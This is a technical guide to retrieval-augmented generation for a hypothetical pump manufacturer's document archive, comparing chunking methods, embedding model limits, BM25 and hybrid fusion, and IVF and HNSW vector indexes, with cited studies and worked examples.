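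The evidence from dense retrieval doesn't favour overlap either. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, embedded Wikipedia articles with the BGE-M3 model and used exact search to select chunks up to a limit of 2,048 tokens. They measured how often the selected chunks covered all the evidence a question needed. Adding an overlap of 32 or 64 tokens to their 304-token chunks lowered this share by 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points in English, presumably because repeated text took up space. Only the second drop was clearly larger than the margin of error, and the share hardly changed in Chinese. Qu, Tu and Bao (2025), in *Is Semantic Chunking Worth the Computational Cost?*, also used embeddings and found no notable improvement from overlapping chunks by one sentence. Zero overlap is therefore the better starting point for the pump archive.

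### Whether better boundaries pay off

Semantic chunking has to embed every sentence before it can embed any chunks. Qu and colleagues tested whether the results justify this extra computation by comparing fixed groups of sentences with two semantic methods. One split the text where neighbouring sentences differed most. The other clustered sentences by both meaning and position, so a chunk could contain sentences that were not adjacent.

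The first semantic method did far better than fixed chunks on some collections whose long documents the researchers had built by joining short, unrelated texts. A semantic chunker is good at finding where one such text ends and the next begins. On one of these collections, Natural Questions, the method's F1 score for finding the right documents was 63.9, against 43.8 for fixed chunks. F1 balances the share of relevant documents found against the share of found documents that are relevant. On all four collections of natural documents, fixed chunks scored 1 to 4 points higher. When the task was to find the evidence sentences, the methods' scores never differed by more than 1.6 points, and BERTScore for the generated answers was nearly identical.

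The corpus explains the largest gains reported for semantic chunking. An archive of scanned files that each contain several unrelated letters might see similar gains, but a manual with headings probably would not. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer, 2026) found no advantage for chunking by clustering on 13 theses, although 44% of its faithfulness scores failed to compute.

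Bennani and Moslonka also found that sentence-preserving and semantic chunks were statistically tied up to a budget of about 5,000 tokens, beyond which semantic chunks did slightly better. Plain token windows did worse than both. This last result conflicts with a larger comparison, *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which found that token windows and sentence-preserving chunks performed about equally well. With 1 million Wikipedia articles and three embedding models, the two methods differed by at most 0.4 percentage points in how often they returned the right document in the top 100 results.

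Both teams used Natural Questions and Wikipedia, so the corpus can't explain this conflict, but their retrievers and scoring differed. Caspari and colleagues counted a search as successful if it returned any chunk from the right document. Cutting a sentence in half hardly affects that score, but it can greatly affect an answer generated from the chunk. So the sentence-preserving method is the safer choice for a RAG system, although it indexed documents more slowly in their tests.

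Many comparisons share this weakness of scoring whole documents. Zhou and colleagues tested chunking methods on six small collections with four embedding models. Splitting by paragraph scored highest on average with three of the models, and fixed windows scored highest with the fourth. LumberChunker scored nearly as well but processed 1.1 documents a second, against 1,854 for paragraph splitting. The paragraph scores barely changed under late chunking, which suggests that most documents were a single paragraph and were never split. These results are therefore little help in deciding how to split 3,000-token manuals. When the same team searched for a specific paragraph within a single book, LumberChunker came first with every embedding model. Longer chunks tended to score better in that test, partly because any overlap with the right paragraph counted as a hit.

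Unequal chunk sizes distort other results too. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight chunkers without holding chunk size equal. A semantic method beat fixed windows in average recall among the top ten chunks, 54% to 45%. But where a dataset didn't mark the answer's location, every chunk of the right document counted as relevant. A method that made more chunks therefore had more relevant chunks to fit into the same ten places, which could lower its recall. The gap was much smaller in the share of questions with a relevant chunk in the top five (89% against 88%) and in the judged quality of answers (3.86 against 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5).

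Different chunking methods can split the same documents into very different numbers of chunks. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), the same files gave 911 structure-aware chunks, 4,014 fixed-size ones and 10,685 semantic ones. The structure-aware chunks were therefore, on average, more than four times as long as the fixed-size ones. Retrieving ten of them would give the generator far more text, so a comparison at equal k would favour structure-aware chunking even if its boundaries were no better.

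The best evidence for following a document's structure comes from de Moura Júnior and colleagues. Their program picked a chunking method for each document using measures such as how often a boundary split a table or separated a pronoun from the name it referred to. With ten passages per question, the system answered 65 of 99 questions, compared with 49 using either a standard recursive splitter or one-page chunks. Chunk length can't explain the difference, because the program's chunks averaged 724 tokens, against 773 and 669 for the other two methods. But GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, answered them and judged the answers, and the questions counted as answered may include some answered incorrectly.

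Bian and colleagues found no such benefit. At an equal budget of 2,048 tokens, fixed windows retrieved all the evidence for 96.7% of English questions, and a method that followed paragraphs did so for 96.8%. The two studies may differ because Wikipedia articles are mostly plain prose, while the other team's PDFs contained tables, footnotes and numbered legal articles. Fixed windows already scored nearly 97%, which also left little room for improvement. Some results on structure are harder to reconcile. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 methods on documents from six domains and found that groups of paragraphs scored almost twice as high as windows of a fixed number of characters.

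Splitting at paragraph boundaries also reduces how much text has to be embedded again after an edit, whatever its effect on retrieval quality. If someone inserts a sentence near the start of a manual, every later fixed token window shifts, and the program has to embed the shifted chunks again. After real Wikipedia edits, Bian and colleagues had to recompute 57% of the embedding input for English articles with fixed windows and 38% with paragraph-based chunks. In one article where only 0.13% of the text had changed, the figures were 49% and 8%.

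### Late chunking and context notes on larger collections

Günther and colleagues tested late chunking on four small collections with three embedding models. For fixed-size chunks, it raised the average nDCG@10 from 52.2 to 54.0 out of 100. This score is higher when relevant documents are closer to the top of the first ten results. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the original result. Over six collections, late chunking changed their averages for fixed-size chunks by −0.6% to +7.2%, depending on the model.

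Within a single book, however, late chunking lowered the average score for all four of their models, by 4% to 53%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shared context makes chunks of the same document too similar to tell apart. This could be a serious drawback for the pump archive, where late chunking might make the P-40 manual easier to find but the warranty paragraph in it harder to find. A test that scores whole documents would show only the improvement.

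In Caspari and colleagues' tests, late chunking didn't help even with whole documents. On web pages, it found the right document among the top 100 results less often than plain token windows did, and the gap grew from 1–3 percentage points with 10,000 documents to 6–9 points with 1 million. The small collections in the other two studies may therefore have made late chunking look better than it would on larger ones. The choice of embedding models could also partly explain the different results. Zhou and colleagues used only models that average their token vectors, as late chunking assumes, while Caspari and colleagues picked models that differed in size and benchmark performance.

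Results for context notes also conflict. According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal retrieval, the AI company Anthropic reported that notes alone reduced the rate of failed searches among the top 20 results by 35%. Adding a keyword search over the same texts brought the reduction to 49%, and adding a reranker brought it to 67%. These are relative figures, so a 35% reduction would take a failure rate of 10% to 6.5%. Caspari and colleagues rarely found that notes had a significant advantage over simple chunks. With 1 million Wikipedia articles, notes changed the share of right documents in the top 100 by between −0.4 and +0.4 points. Anthropic tested code, fiction and scientific papers, where a chunk may depend more on distant text. Its limit of 20 results also leaves more room for failure than a limit of 100.

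Notes are also expensive to produce. Caspari and colleagues estimated about $10 to $15 for 10,000 Wikipedia articles, which would be $1,000 to $1,500 for a million documents of similar length. Even at 2,000 generated tokens a second, their system would need more than two days for a million articles. Adding the title costs almost nothing and performed as well as or better than notes in most of their settings. For the pump archive, a title such as "P-40 warranty terms" would supply the missing name but not the date.

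### Choosing a chunk size

Bennani and Moslonka recommend chunks of 150 to 300 tokens. With larger chunks, fewer different passages fit into the same budget, and their generator abstained more often. But they tested only one sparse retriever and one small generator. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) also cites evidence that a size that helps with one embedding model can hurt with another, so it's worth testing a few sizes on the archive.

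The test should give each size the same number of tokens in the prompt. For the pump archive, three candidates compare as follows:

| Chunk size | Chunks in the archive | Size of the vectors | k for 3,000 tokens | Tokens at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 tokens | 20 million | 82 GB | 20 | 1,500 |
| 300 tokens | 10 million | 41 GB | 10 | 3,000 |
| 600 tokens | 5 million | 20 GB | 5 | 6,000 |

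At k = 10, the largest chunks would put four times as much text in the prompt as the smallest, and would probably contain more of the evidence for that reason alone. A fair comparison could go like this:

1. Set a budget, here 3,000 tokens, and count titles, notes and repeated text towards it. The best total is a separate question, because a longer prompt can also make answers worse.
2. Cut the documents at each size without overlap, keep sentences whole, prefer paragraph boundaries, and put the title in front. Merge short remainders with a neighbour.
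3. Before embedding anything, check that at least one chunk contains each marked piece of evidence in full. This needs only a comparison of text positions and catches losses like Muthyam's.
4. Embed the chunks and use exact search, so that errors of the index don't affect the result. At 0.4 seconds per question, 300 questions take two minutes with the 300-token chunks. Testing on a sample of documents saves embedding time but makes the search easier. With one embedding model, Caspari and colleagues found 83% of the right documents among 10,000 web pages and 57% among 1 million. The best two sizes should therefore go through a final test on the whole archive.
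5. For each question, add chunks in order of rank until the budget is full, and record whether they contain all the evidence. Then compare the sizes question by question and resample the differences to get a confidence interval.
6. If the interval leaves no clear winner, take the size with fewer vectors, unless the generator abstains more often with it. Repeat the test after any change of embedding model.

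## Choosing an embedding model and finding its limit

An index can only approximate the ranking that exact search would give over the same vectors, so it can't make up for a poor embedding model. The first thing to measure for any model is therefore its gold recall under exact search, at several values of k. If gold recall is 60% at k = 10 and 90% at k = 100, most of the passages missing from the top 10 are in the top 100. A larger k could recover them, and so could reordering the top 100 with a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each passage together. If gold recall is still only 63% at k = 100, the engineer needs a different model, different chunks or another kind of search.

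### Separating the embedding's loss from the index's

In *VecDBLens*, Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured the two losses separately. They ran exact search with each embedding model, then replaced it with approximate indexes and computed retention, which is gold recall with the index divided by gold recall with exact search. Their main test was text-to-image retrieval, where the query is a caption and the gold result is the image it describes.

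| Index | Mean retention at k = 10, all settings | With the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| CAGRA (a graph index for GPUs) | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| HNSW (a graph index) | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| IVFPQ (clusters of compressed vectors) | 0.793 | 0.908 |

Recall varied far more between embedding models than between graph indexes. Under exact search, the best of three models had a mean recall of 0.70 and the worst 0.22. IVFPQ's loss is large, but it comes from both clustering and compression, so it shows little about the effect of clustering alone.

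A smaller test on Chinese text is closer to the pump archive. It used 393 questions and 4.9 million passages, and scored rankings by nDCG@10, here on a scale from 0 to 1. With the better of two models, exact search scored 0.597, HNSW scored the same at every search effort setting, and IVFPQ scored between 0.482 and 0.578. The other model scored 0.006 even with exact search. This was partly because it read only the first 64 tokens of each passage, which truncated more than half of the passages, so a model's input limit is worth checking before anything else.

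Retention also depends on the embedding model, so the engineer has to measure it again after switching models. Searching with a better model may also take more computing resources. The strongest model in the image test produced 4,096 numbers per vector, which would increase the pump archive from 41 GB to 164 GB.

### How training decides what is near

Most embedding models learn from matched pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training moves the two vectors of a pair together and pushes the question away from other passages, called negatives, which often come from the other pairs in the same batch. A common loss for one question is

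loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ],

where s⁺ is the question's cosine with its own passage, each s⁻ is its cosine with a negative, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences.

If τ = 0.1, a matching passage scores 0.8 and two negatives score 0.7 and 0.3, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 20, so the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. Raising the matching passage's score to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.13. In the original example, the negative at 0.3 contributes only 20 of the 4,098 in the denominator, so it has almost no effect on training. Developers therefore often add hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the question but don't answer it.

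Nothing in this procedure checks whether a passage answers the question. If most negatives concern other subjects, a model can reach a low loss by recognizing the topic, and it has little reason to separate two warranty clauses that differ in one word. These are the kinds of near miss to include in a test of the pump archive:

| Difference | Question | Passage that could rank too high |
|---|---|---|
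| Negation | Which parts does the P-40 warranty not cover? | The P-40 warranty covers the motor and housing. |
| Number | What is the flow rate at 30 bar? | At 80 bar the flow rate is 12 litres a minute. |
| Rare name | How long is the warranty on the P-40? | The P-44 has a warranty of 24 months. |
| Date | What was the warranty before March 2024? | Since March 2024 the warranty has been 36 months. |

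How often a model makes such mistakes depends on its training. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, measured the angles between short phrases in a small Qwen3 embedding model. "Black tea" and "iced tea" were 33° apart, a cosine of 0.84, while "feta cheese" and "wrestling" were 62° apart, a cosine of 0.48. A search for people who like black tea can easily return people who like iced tea. The paper also cites earlier studies in which embedding models failed on simple questions about named entities and on queries with logical operators.

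Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on an archive's own pairs, can improve retrieval of one kind of text while worsening it for another. In *RAGAL* (2026), a technical-support assistant for a government agency, fine-tuning the model on support tickets raised recall of the right tickets at k = 10 from 0.663 to 0.850 but lowered recall of the right documents from 0.881 to 0.849. The loss appeared only in a separate test built for documents, and adding generated questions about documents to the training data repaired it. The pump manufacturer would need separate scores for manuals, contracts and service notes.

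### How many combinations a vector space can hold

Better training may not be enough if the vectors have too few dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on the number required. Take n documents with vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is a query vector, also of length 1, that scores each member of the set at least 2γ above every other document. Then

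d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

The proof uses a limit on how many query vectors fit into the space. Any two different sets S and T each contain a document that the other lacks. For the query for S, the document from S must score at least 2γ above the one from T, and for the query for T, the reverse must hold. Because the document vectors have length 1, this is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. That ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most that many queries, and therefore at most that many sets.

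With γ = 0.1 and 10 million documents, the bound is 61 dimensions for k = 10, 521 for k = 100 and 4,257 for k = 1,000. The pump archive's 1,024 dimensions meet it for k = 10 and k = 100, but the bound is only a minimum. Weller and colleagues also let an optimizer move query and document vectors freely, with no text involved, until every pair of documents had its own query. For 100 documents, the optimizer needed more than 18 dimensions, while the bound is 4. Extending their curve to 1,024 dimensions gives a limit of about 4 million documents, fewer than the pump archive's 10 million chunks. This is a very long extrapolation, since the experiment stopped at 45 dimensions, and it assumes that users might ask for any of the archive's 50 trillion pairs of chunks.

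To test real models, the team built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 invented profiles that each list what a person likes. Its 1,000 queries take the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has two gold documents. All the gold documents come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

| Retriever | Gold recall at k = 100 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% |
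| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, one vector per token | 54.8% |
| BM25 keyword search | 93.6% |

Promptriever scored highest of the six single-vector models on LIMIT. Qwen3 had the highest score of the six on BEIR, a widely used collection of retrieval tasks, but the second lowest on LIMIT, so a model's leaderboard position is a poor guide to how well it handles this kind of query. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly with all 46 gold profiles in its prompt, so the task isn't hard for a model that can read the text.

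### Does dimension explain the failures?

The number of embedding dimensions is probably not the limiting factor on LIMIT. S and colleagues point out that if each query has at most k relevant documents, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to rank those documents first. LIMIT has k = 2, so five dimensions would be enough.

Their argument uses polynomials. Number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that documents 2 and 4 out of five are relevant. The polynomial

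−(x − 1.5)(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 4.5)

is about 0.94 at x = 2 and x = 4, and negative at 1, 3 and 5. It has degree 4 and therefore five coefficients, which become the query vector. Document x gets the vector (1, x, x², x³, x⁴), and the inner product of the two is the polynomial's value at x. With k relevant documents the sign changes at most 2k times, so 2k + 1 coefficients suffice however many documents there are.

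This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the polynomial doesn't guarantee a minimum gap between scores. In a large archive the gaps would become far too small for ordinary stored numbers to represent, and Weller and colleagues note that such a construction needs unlimited precision in general. The theorem with its margin doesn't explain the models' scores on LIMIT either. Even if every pair of the 50,000 profiles needed its own query, the bound at γ = 0.1 would be only 9 dimensions, and the optimizer fitted the 46 gold profiles into 12, so models with thousands of dimensions fail for some other reason.

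One possible explanation is that the text is unfamiliar, since long lists of unrelated likes are rare in training data. Fine-tuning experiments give conflicting evidence. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a model on similar profiles with different attributes, and gold recall at k = 10 reached only 2.8%. S and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on part of LIMIT and raised gold recall at k = 10 from about 1% to 40% on the rest, and some of their other LIMIT-like training sets worked about as well. The difference may be due to the choice of model. Fine-tuning also lowered the second model's recall at k = 100 on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web-search questions, from 63% to 38%.

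In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) asked whether poor retrieval comes from the document vectors or the query vectors. They kept the document vectors fixed and used a program to search, for each query, for the vector that best ranked the gold documents first. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors reached at least 95% recall, while the embedding models' own query vectors rarely exceeded 50%. The comparison favors the document vectors, because the program was given the gold documents, and with hundreds of dimensions it can nearly always find a direction that singles out a few documents. Still, it shows that better query vectors could improve retrieval without changing the document vectors. The difficulty is finding them for new questions. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model reached 98% recall on its training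 questions but 25% on new ones.

Multi-vector models avoid much of the problem by keeping one vector per token. For each token in the question, they find the most similar token in the document, then add up these similarities. After fine-tuning, S and colleagues' multi-vector model solved LIMIT completely and lost only about one point on MS MARCO. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) later constructed tasks that multi-vector embeddings of moderate size can rank correctly but that would require a single vector of exponential size. However, multi-vector models need much more storage. With 300 token vectors per chunk, of 128 numbers each, the pump archive would need about 1.5 TB before compression, instead of 41 GB.

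### Why a small test looks too good

A small sample makes an embedding model look better than it is, as it does a chunk size, because it holds fewer irrelevant chunks that could outscore the gold passage. S and colleagues found that the scores of irrelevant documents roughly follow a bell curve. If the gold passage scores four standard deviations above their mean, about one irrelevant chunk in 32,000 scores higher. In a sample of 100,000 chunks, that is about three, so the gold passage ranks in the top ten. In the full 10 million, it is more than 300, so exact search misses the passage even at k = 100.

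Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) observed this in *BrowseComp-Plus* when they enlarged a collection from 100,000 to 9.8 million documents. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the share of evidence documents found in the top 100 fell from 48% to 38%. Some of the added documents may have been relevant but unlabeled, which would exaggerate the loss. BM25's share rose from 5% to 8%, perhaps because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is.

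### Adding keyword search

Keyword search fails on different questions, which makes it a useful partner for vectors. BM25 gives a document d the score

Σ w(t) · f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b·L/L̄)),

summed over the words t in the question. Here f is how often the word occurs in d, L is the document's length, L̄ the average length and w(t) the weight that favours rare words. If "P-40" occurs in 2,000 of the 10 million chunks and "pump" in 4 million, a common formula gives them weights of 8.5 and 0.9. An exact match on the model number therefore counts far more than any number of general remarks about pumps, provided the software doesn't split "P-40" into "P" and "40".

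The setting k₁ controls how much repeating a word adds to a document's score, and b controls how strongly length counts against the document. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one when k₁ = 0.9, and 7.4 times as much when k₁ = 25. The choice of k₁ matters for whole manuals, but less for 300-token chunks, which rarely repeat a word that often.

BM25 does poorly when a query and a document use different words for the same thing. When Weller and colleagues replaced the likes in a 46-profile version of LIMIT with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. On ordinary text, whether BM25 or an embedding model does better depends on the domain. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), the 2021 BEIR study found that embedding models beat BM25 on data like their training data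 and lost to it elsewhere. Current embedding models are much stronger, but an archive full of part numbers may still be unlike anything in their training data.

A hybrid system runs both searches and merges the results. Their scores have different scales, so reciprocal rank fusion uses only the ranks. Each passage receives 1/(c + rank) from every list that contains it, usually with c = 60. Suppose vector search returns the P-44 terms, the current P-40 terms and the old P-40 datasheet, in that order, and keyword search returns a P-40 parts list, the current terms and the datasheet:

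| Passage | Vector rank | Keyword rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current P-40 terms | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.0323 |
| Old P-40 datasheet | 3 | 3 | 1/63 + 1/63 = 0.0317 |
| P-44 terms | 1 | not listed | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| P-40 parts list | not listed | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

The current terms come first although neither search ranked them first. The outdated datasheet comes second because fusion doesn't take dates into account. Fusion can also make results worse, because a passage that ranks 61st in both lists beats one that ranks first in only one. If only vector search finds the gold passage, mediocre passages that appear in both lists can push it out of the top ten. Nevertheless, in *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of code search, fusion with fixed settings beat vector search alone on 539 held-out queries, and no program that chose between the methods for each query did better.

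### When search agents benefit from vectors

An agent that can search repeatedly may need vectors less, because it can rephrase a query that failed. BrowseComp-Plus tests this with 830 hard research questions that often need evidence from several documents. When Chen and colleagues used each whole question as a single query, the top five results contained 18.5% of the gold documents with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 1.4% with BM25. Agents narrowed this gap but didn't close it. GPT-5, searching more than 20 times per question, answered 70.1% correctly with the embedding model and 55.9% with BM25. Claude Opus 4 searched about half as often and scored 36.1% with the embedding model and 15.5% with BM25. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% correctly with the embedding model and 93.5% when given all the evidence, so most of its errors came from the search.

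Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, showed that a better set-up makes BM25 competitive. They raised k₁ to 25, retrieved 1,000 documents per search instead of five, and gave the agent tools to browse the ranking and read documents in full. GPT-5 then scored 74.6%, against 73.0% for Chen and colleagues' embedding-based agent with the same judge. That agent had neither the deep ranking nor the reading tools, so the result doesn't show that BM25 is the better retriever. With the newer GPT-5.5, the BM25 agent scored 83.1%.

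The collection matters too. In *SAGE* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, BM25 consistently beat embedding models. SAGE's documents are twice as long as those in BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer often appears near the beginning, within the part the embedding model encodes.

Even grep, a tool that finds exact strings and patterns, can do well. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of language model and agent software. When results went straight into the prompt, grep scored higher in all ten, by 2 to 23 percentage points. When the agent had to open a file to see the results, vector search scored higher in five. The agent software mattered about as much as the search method. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in one program and 76.7% in another.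 However, each search covered only one user's history, and the higher-scoring program gave the agent 15 vector search results before it began, even in the grep condition.

Vectors therefore help most when the question and the evidence use different words and the system can't search again. A capable agent can often guess the missing words. *Embeddings vs. Grep* found that BM25 performed as well as an embedding index once a single language model call had drafted likely code identifiers. The technician's question gets only one search, so hybrid retrieval is the safer starting point for the pump archive, with vector search alone as the baseline it has to beat.

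## Choosing between exhaustive, partitioned and graph indexes

An exhaustive, or flat, index performs exact search, so it misses no neighbours. A partitioned index reads only a few lists of vectors, and a graph index follows links from vector to vector towards the question, so both can miss some neighbours. The three also differ in memory use, build time and how easily new documents can be added.

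### The flat index

A flat index is an array of vectors, and every search reads all of it. It needs no training and has no settings. The pump archive's 0.4 seconds per question would be too slow for a busy service, but a flat index is still the best choice in several situations.

One reason to use a flat (exhaustive) index is that you only need to run a small number of searches. According to Faiss' *Guidelines to choose an index*, 1,000 to 10,000 searches are too few for a faster index to save more time than it takes to build. With a flat index, searching the pump archive for 10,000 questions would take 67 minutes one by one, and less in batches. Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.5 hours to build a graph index over about twice as many passages. Most evaluation runs are therefore quicker with a flat index.

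Exhaustive search also works well for small archives. At the speed assumed for the pump archive, reading 100,000 chunks takes about 4 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with generation time.

A narrow filter can leave few chunks to search, even in a large archive. If the technician searches only the P-40 documents, the program can select those chunks first and compare the question only with them. Douze and colleagues did this in a competition whenever they expected the filter to leave less than 0.03% of the vectors. In the pump archive, that threshold would be 3,000 chunks, which take about a tenth of a millisecond to read.

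### Inverted files: searching a few lists

The usual partitioned index is the inverted file (IVF). It groups vectors around central points called centroids, which the k-means algorithm finds. The algorithm starts with, say, 4,096 randomly chosen vectors as centroids. It assigns each training vector to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the centroids hardly move. A sample of the archive is enough for training. The recommended sample size for Faiss is 30 to 256 vectors per centroid, or about 123,000 to 1 million vectors for 4,096 centroids.

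The program then compares all 10 million chunks with the centroids and puts each chunk in the list of its nearest centroid. Each list holds 2,441 chunks on average.

At query time the index compares the question with the 4,096 centroids, chooses the nearest few lists and reads those in full. The number of lists it reads is nprobe, the search-effort setting of an IVF index. With N vectors in nlist lists of equal length, the number of comparisons is

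nlist + nprobe × N / nlist.

For nprobe = 16, the search makes 4,096 + 16 × 2,441, or about 43,000, comparisons. That is 0.43% of the number in an exact search, and it cuts the reading time from 0.4 seconds to under 2 milliseconds.

The true number of vectors read is usually higher because lists vary in length and questions tend to fall where the vectors are dense. Suppose one list holds 150 vectors and another 50. If questions are distributed like the vectors, three quarters of them go to the longer list, so the average search reads 125 vectors instead of 100. Douze and colleagues call the ratio of 125 to 100, or 1.25, the imbalance factor.

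If nprobe stayed at 16, the formula would give its lowest value at √(16 × 10,000,000), or about 12,600 lists. But as the number of lists grows, each covers less space, so the search has to read more of them to find the same neighbours. In tests on image vectors, Douze and colleagues found that the best number of lists was about 15 to 20 times √N, which would be 47,000 to 63,000 for the pump archive. The Faiss guidelines recommend 65,536 lists for 1 to 10 million vectors.

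With that many lists, comparing the question with every centroid would take more work than reading the lists. *Bang for the Buck* (2025) describes a common solution, which is to build a small graph index over the centroids. The average list would hold only 153 chunks, so a search could read 256 lists for the same 39,000 chunks as before, and these smaller lists would fit more closely around the question.

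### How an inverted file misses a neighbour

Each list covers a cell, the region of space closer to that list's centroid than to any other. An IVF search misses a neighbour when it doesn't read the list containing that neighbour.

On a line with one centroid at 0 and another at 10, the border between their cells is at 5. The question is at 4.8, in the left cell. The chunk with the warranty terms is at 5.1, 0.3 away but in the right cell. The closest chunk in the left cell is at 4.0, 0.8 away. With nprobe = 1, the search reads only the left cell's list and returns the chunk at 4.0. A reranker couldn't fix this, because the search never returned the warranty chunk. With nprobe = 2, the search reads both lists and finds the warranty chunk.

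A cell in 1,024 dimensions can have very many neighbouring cells, compared with at most two on a line. A question's ten nearest chunks may therefore be spread over many lists, some of them not among the 16 nearest to the question. Raising nprobe far enough will find the missed chunks, since reading every list is exact search if the vectors are uncompressed. Another remedy is to store a vector in more than one list, as the SOAR method does. *HAKES* (2025), a paper on a vector database, notes that adding vectors then takes more work.

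### HNSW: building the graph

The most popular graph index is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (2016). Its bottom layer, layer 0, contains every vector. Each higher layer contains a random selection of the vectors in the layer below, so its links span longer distances.

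The program adds vectors one at a time. The main settings are M, which limits the number of links, and efConstruction, which controls how thoroughly the program looks for neighbours to link to. For each new vector it takes these steps:

1. Draw the vector's highest layer at random, so that about one vector in M reaches each next layer. With M = 32, the pump archive would have 10 million vectors in layer 0, about 312,500 in layer 1, 9,800 in layer 2, 300 in layer 3 and 10 in layer 4.
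2. Start at a fixed entry point in the top layer. Move to the linked point closest to the new vector, and repeat until no link leads any closer. Then go down a layer and continue from the same point, until the new vector's highest layer is reached.
3. In that layer and each one below it, search more widely and keep the efConstruction closest points.
4. Choose up to M of these points as neighbours, starting with the closest. Accept a point only if it is closer to the new vector than to every neighbour already accepted.
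5. Add links in both directions. If an older point now has too many (more than M, or usually 2M in layer 0), choose its links again by the rule in step 4.

The rule in step 4 makes the links point in different directions. If a new vector at the edge of a dense cluster of warranty clauses linked only to its closest neighbours, all its links might stay within the cluster, and a search that entered there could get stuck. The rule skips clauses that are close to one already chosen, which leaves room for a link to another cluster.

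### HNSW: searching the graph

A search uses the upper layers to get near the question quickly, then explores layer 0 with a queue of candidates:

1. Go down through the upper layers as in building, always moving to the linked point closest to the question.
2. In layer 0, put the point reached into a queue that has room for efSearch points and keeps them in order of distance from the question.
3. Take the closest point in the queue whose links the search has not yet followed. Compare the question with each linked point that is new to the search and add that point to the queue. If the queue is too long, drop the farthest points.
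4. Repeat step 3 until the search has followed the links of every point in the queue. Then return the k closest points. The queue therefore needs room for at least k.

The following seven points show why queue length matters. The search enters layer 0 at A, and G is the true nearest neighbour.

| Point | Distance from the question | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | B, C |
| B | 6 | A, D, E |
| C | 7 | A |
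| D | 3 | B |
| E | 5 | B, F |
| F | 2 | E, G |
| G | 1 | F |

With efSearch = 1, the search compares B and C and keeps B. From B it compares D and E and keeps D. The only link from D leads back to B, so the search stops and returns D. D is a local optimum because it is closer to the question than any point it links to, even though F and G are closer still.

With efSearch = 2, the queue holds both D and E after the search follows B's links. D has no links to new points, so the search moves on to E, although E is farther from the question than D. E leads to F, and F leads to G. The queue now holds G and F. Neither links to a new point, so the search returns G.

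The queue has to be long enough to keep E, the point that leads towards G. If E were at a distance of 8, it would rank behind D, B and C, so the queue would need room for four points to keep it. If the link between E and F were missing, no queue would be long enough, because there would be no path from A to G.

### What a graph costs

Faiss stores up to 2 × M links per vector in layer 0, at 4 bytes each. With M = 32, this is 256 bytes per vector, or about 2.6 GB for the pump archive. The upper layers add little memory, since only one vector in 32 reaches them. An IVF index needs an 8-byte identifier per vector, or 80 MB in total, plus 17 MB for 4,096 centroids.

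A graph index's links add only 6% to the memory needed for vectors of 1,024 four-byte numbers, so IVF, which people often choose to save memory, saves little in that case. The saving becomes large once the vectors are compressed. If a compressed vector took 64 bytes, its links would take four times as much space as the vector.

Malkov and Yashunin recommend an M between 5 and 48, with higher values for high recall or many dimensions. Douze and colleagues found that results on a million image vectors improved as the number of links per point in the bottom layer rose to 64, and got worse beyond that.

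Building a graph index takes longer than building a simple IVF index because each insertion requires a search. Malkov and Yashunin indexed 10 million vectors of 128 numbers each in three minutes, using 40 processor cores and an efConstruction of 100. The pump archive's vectors are eight times as long, so half an hour is a reasonable guess for similar hardware.

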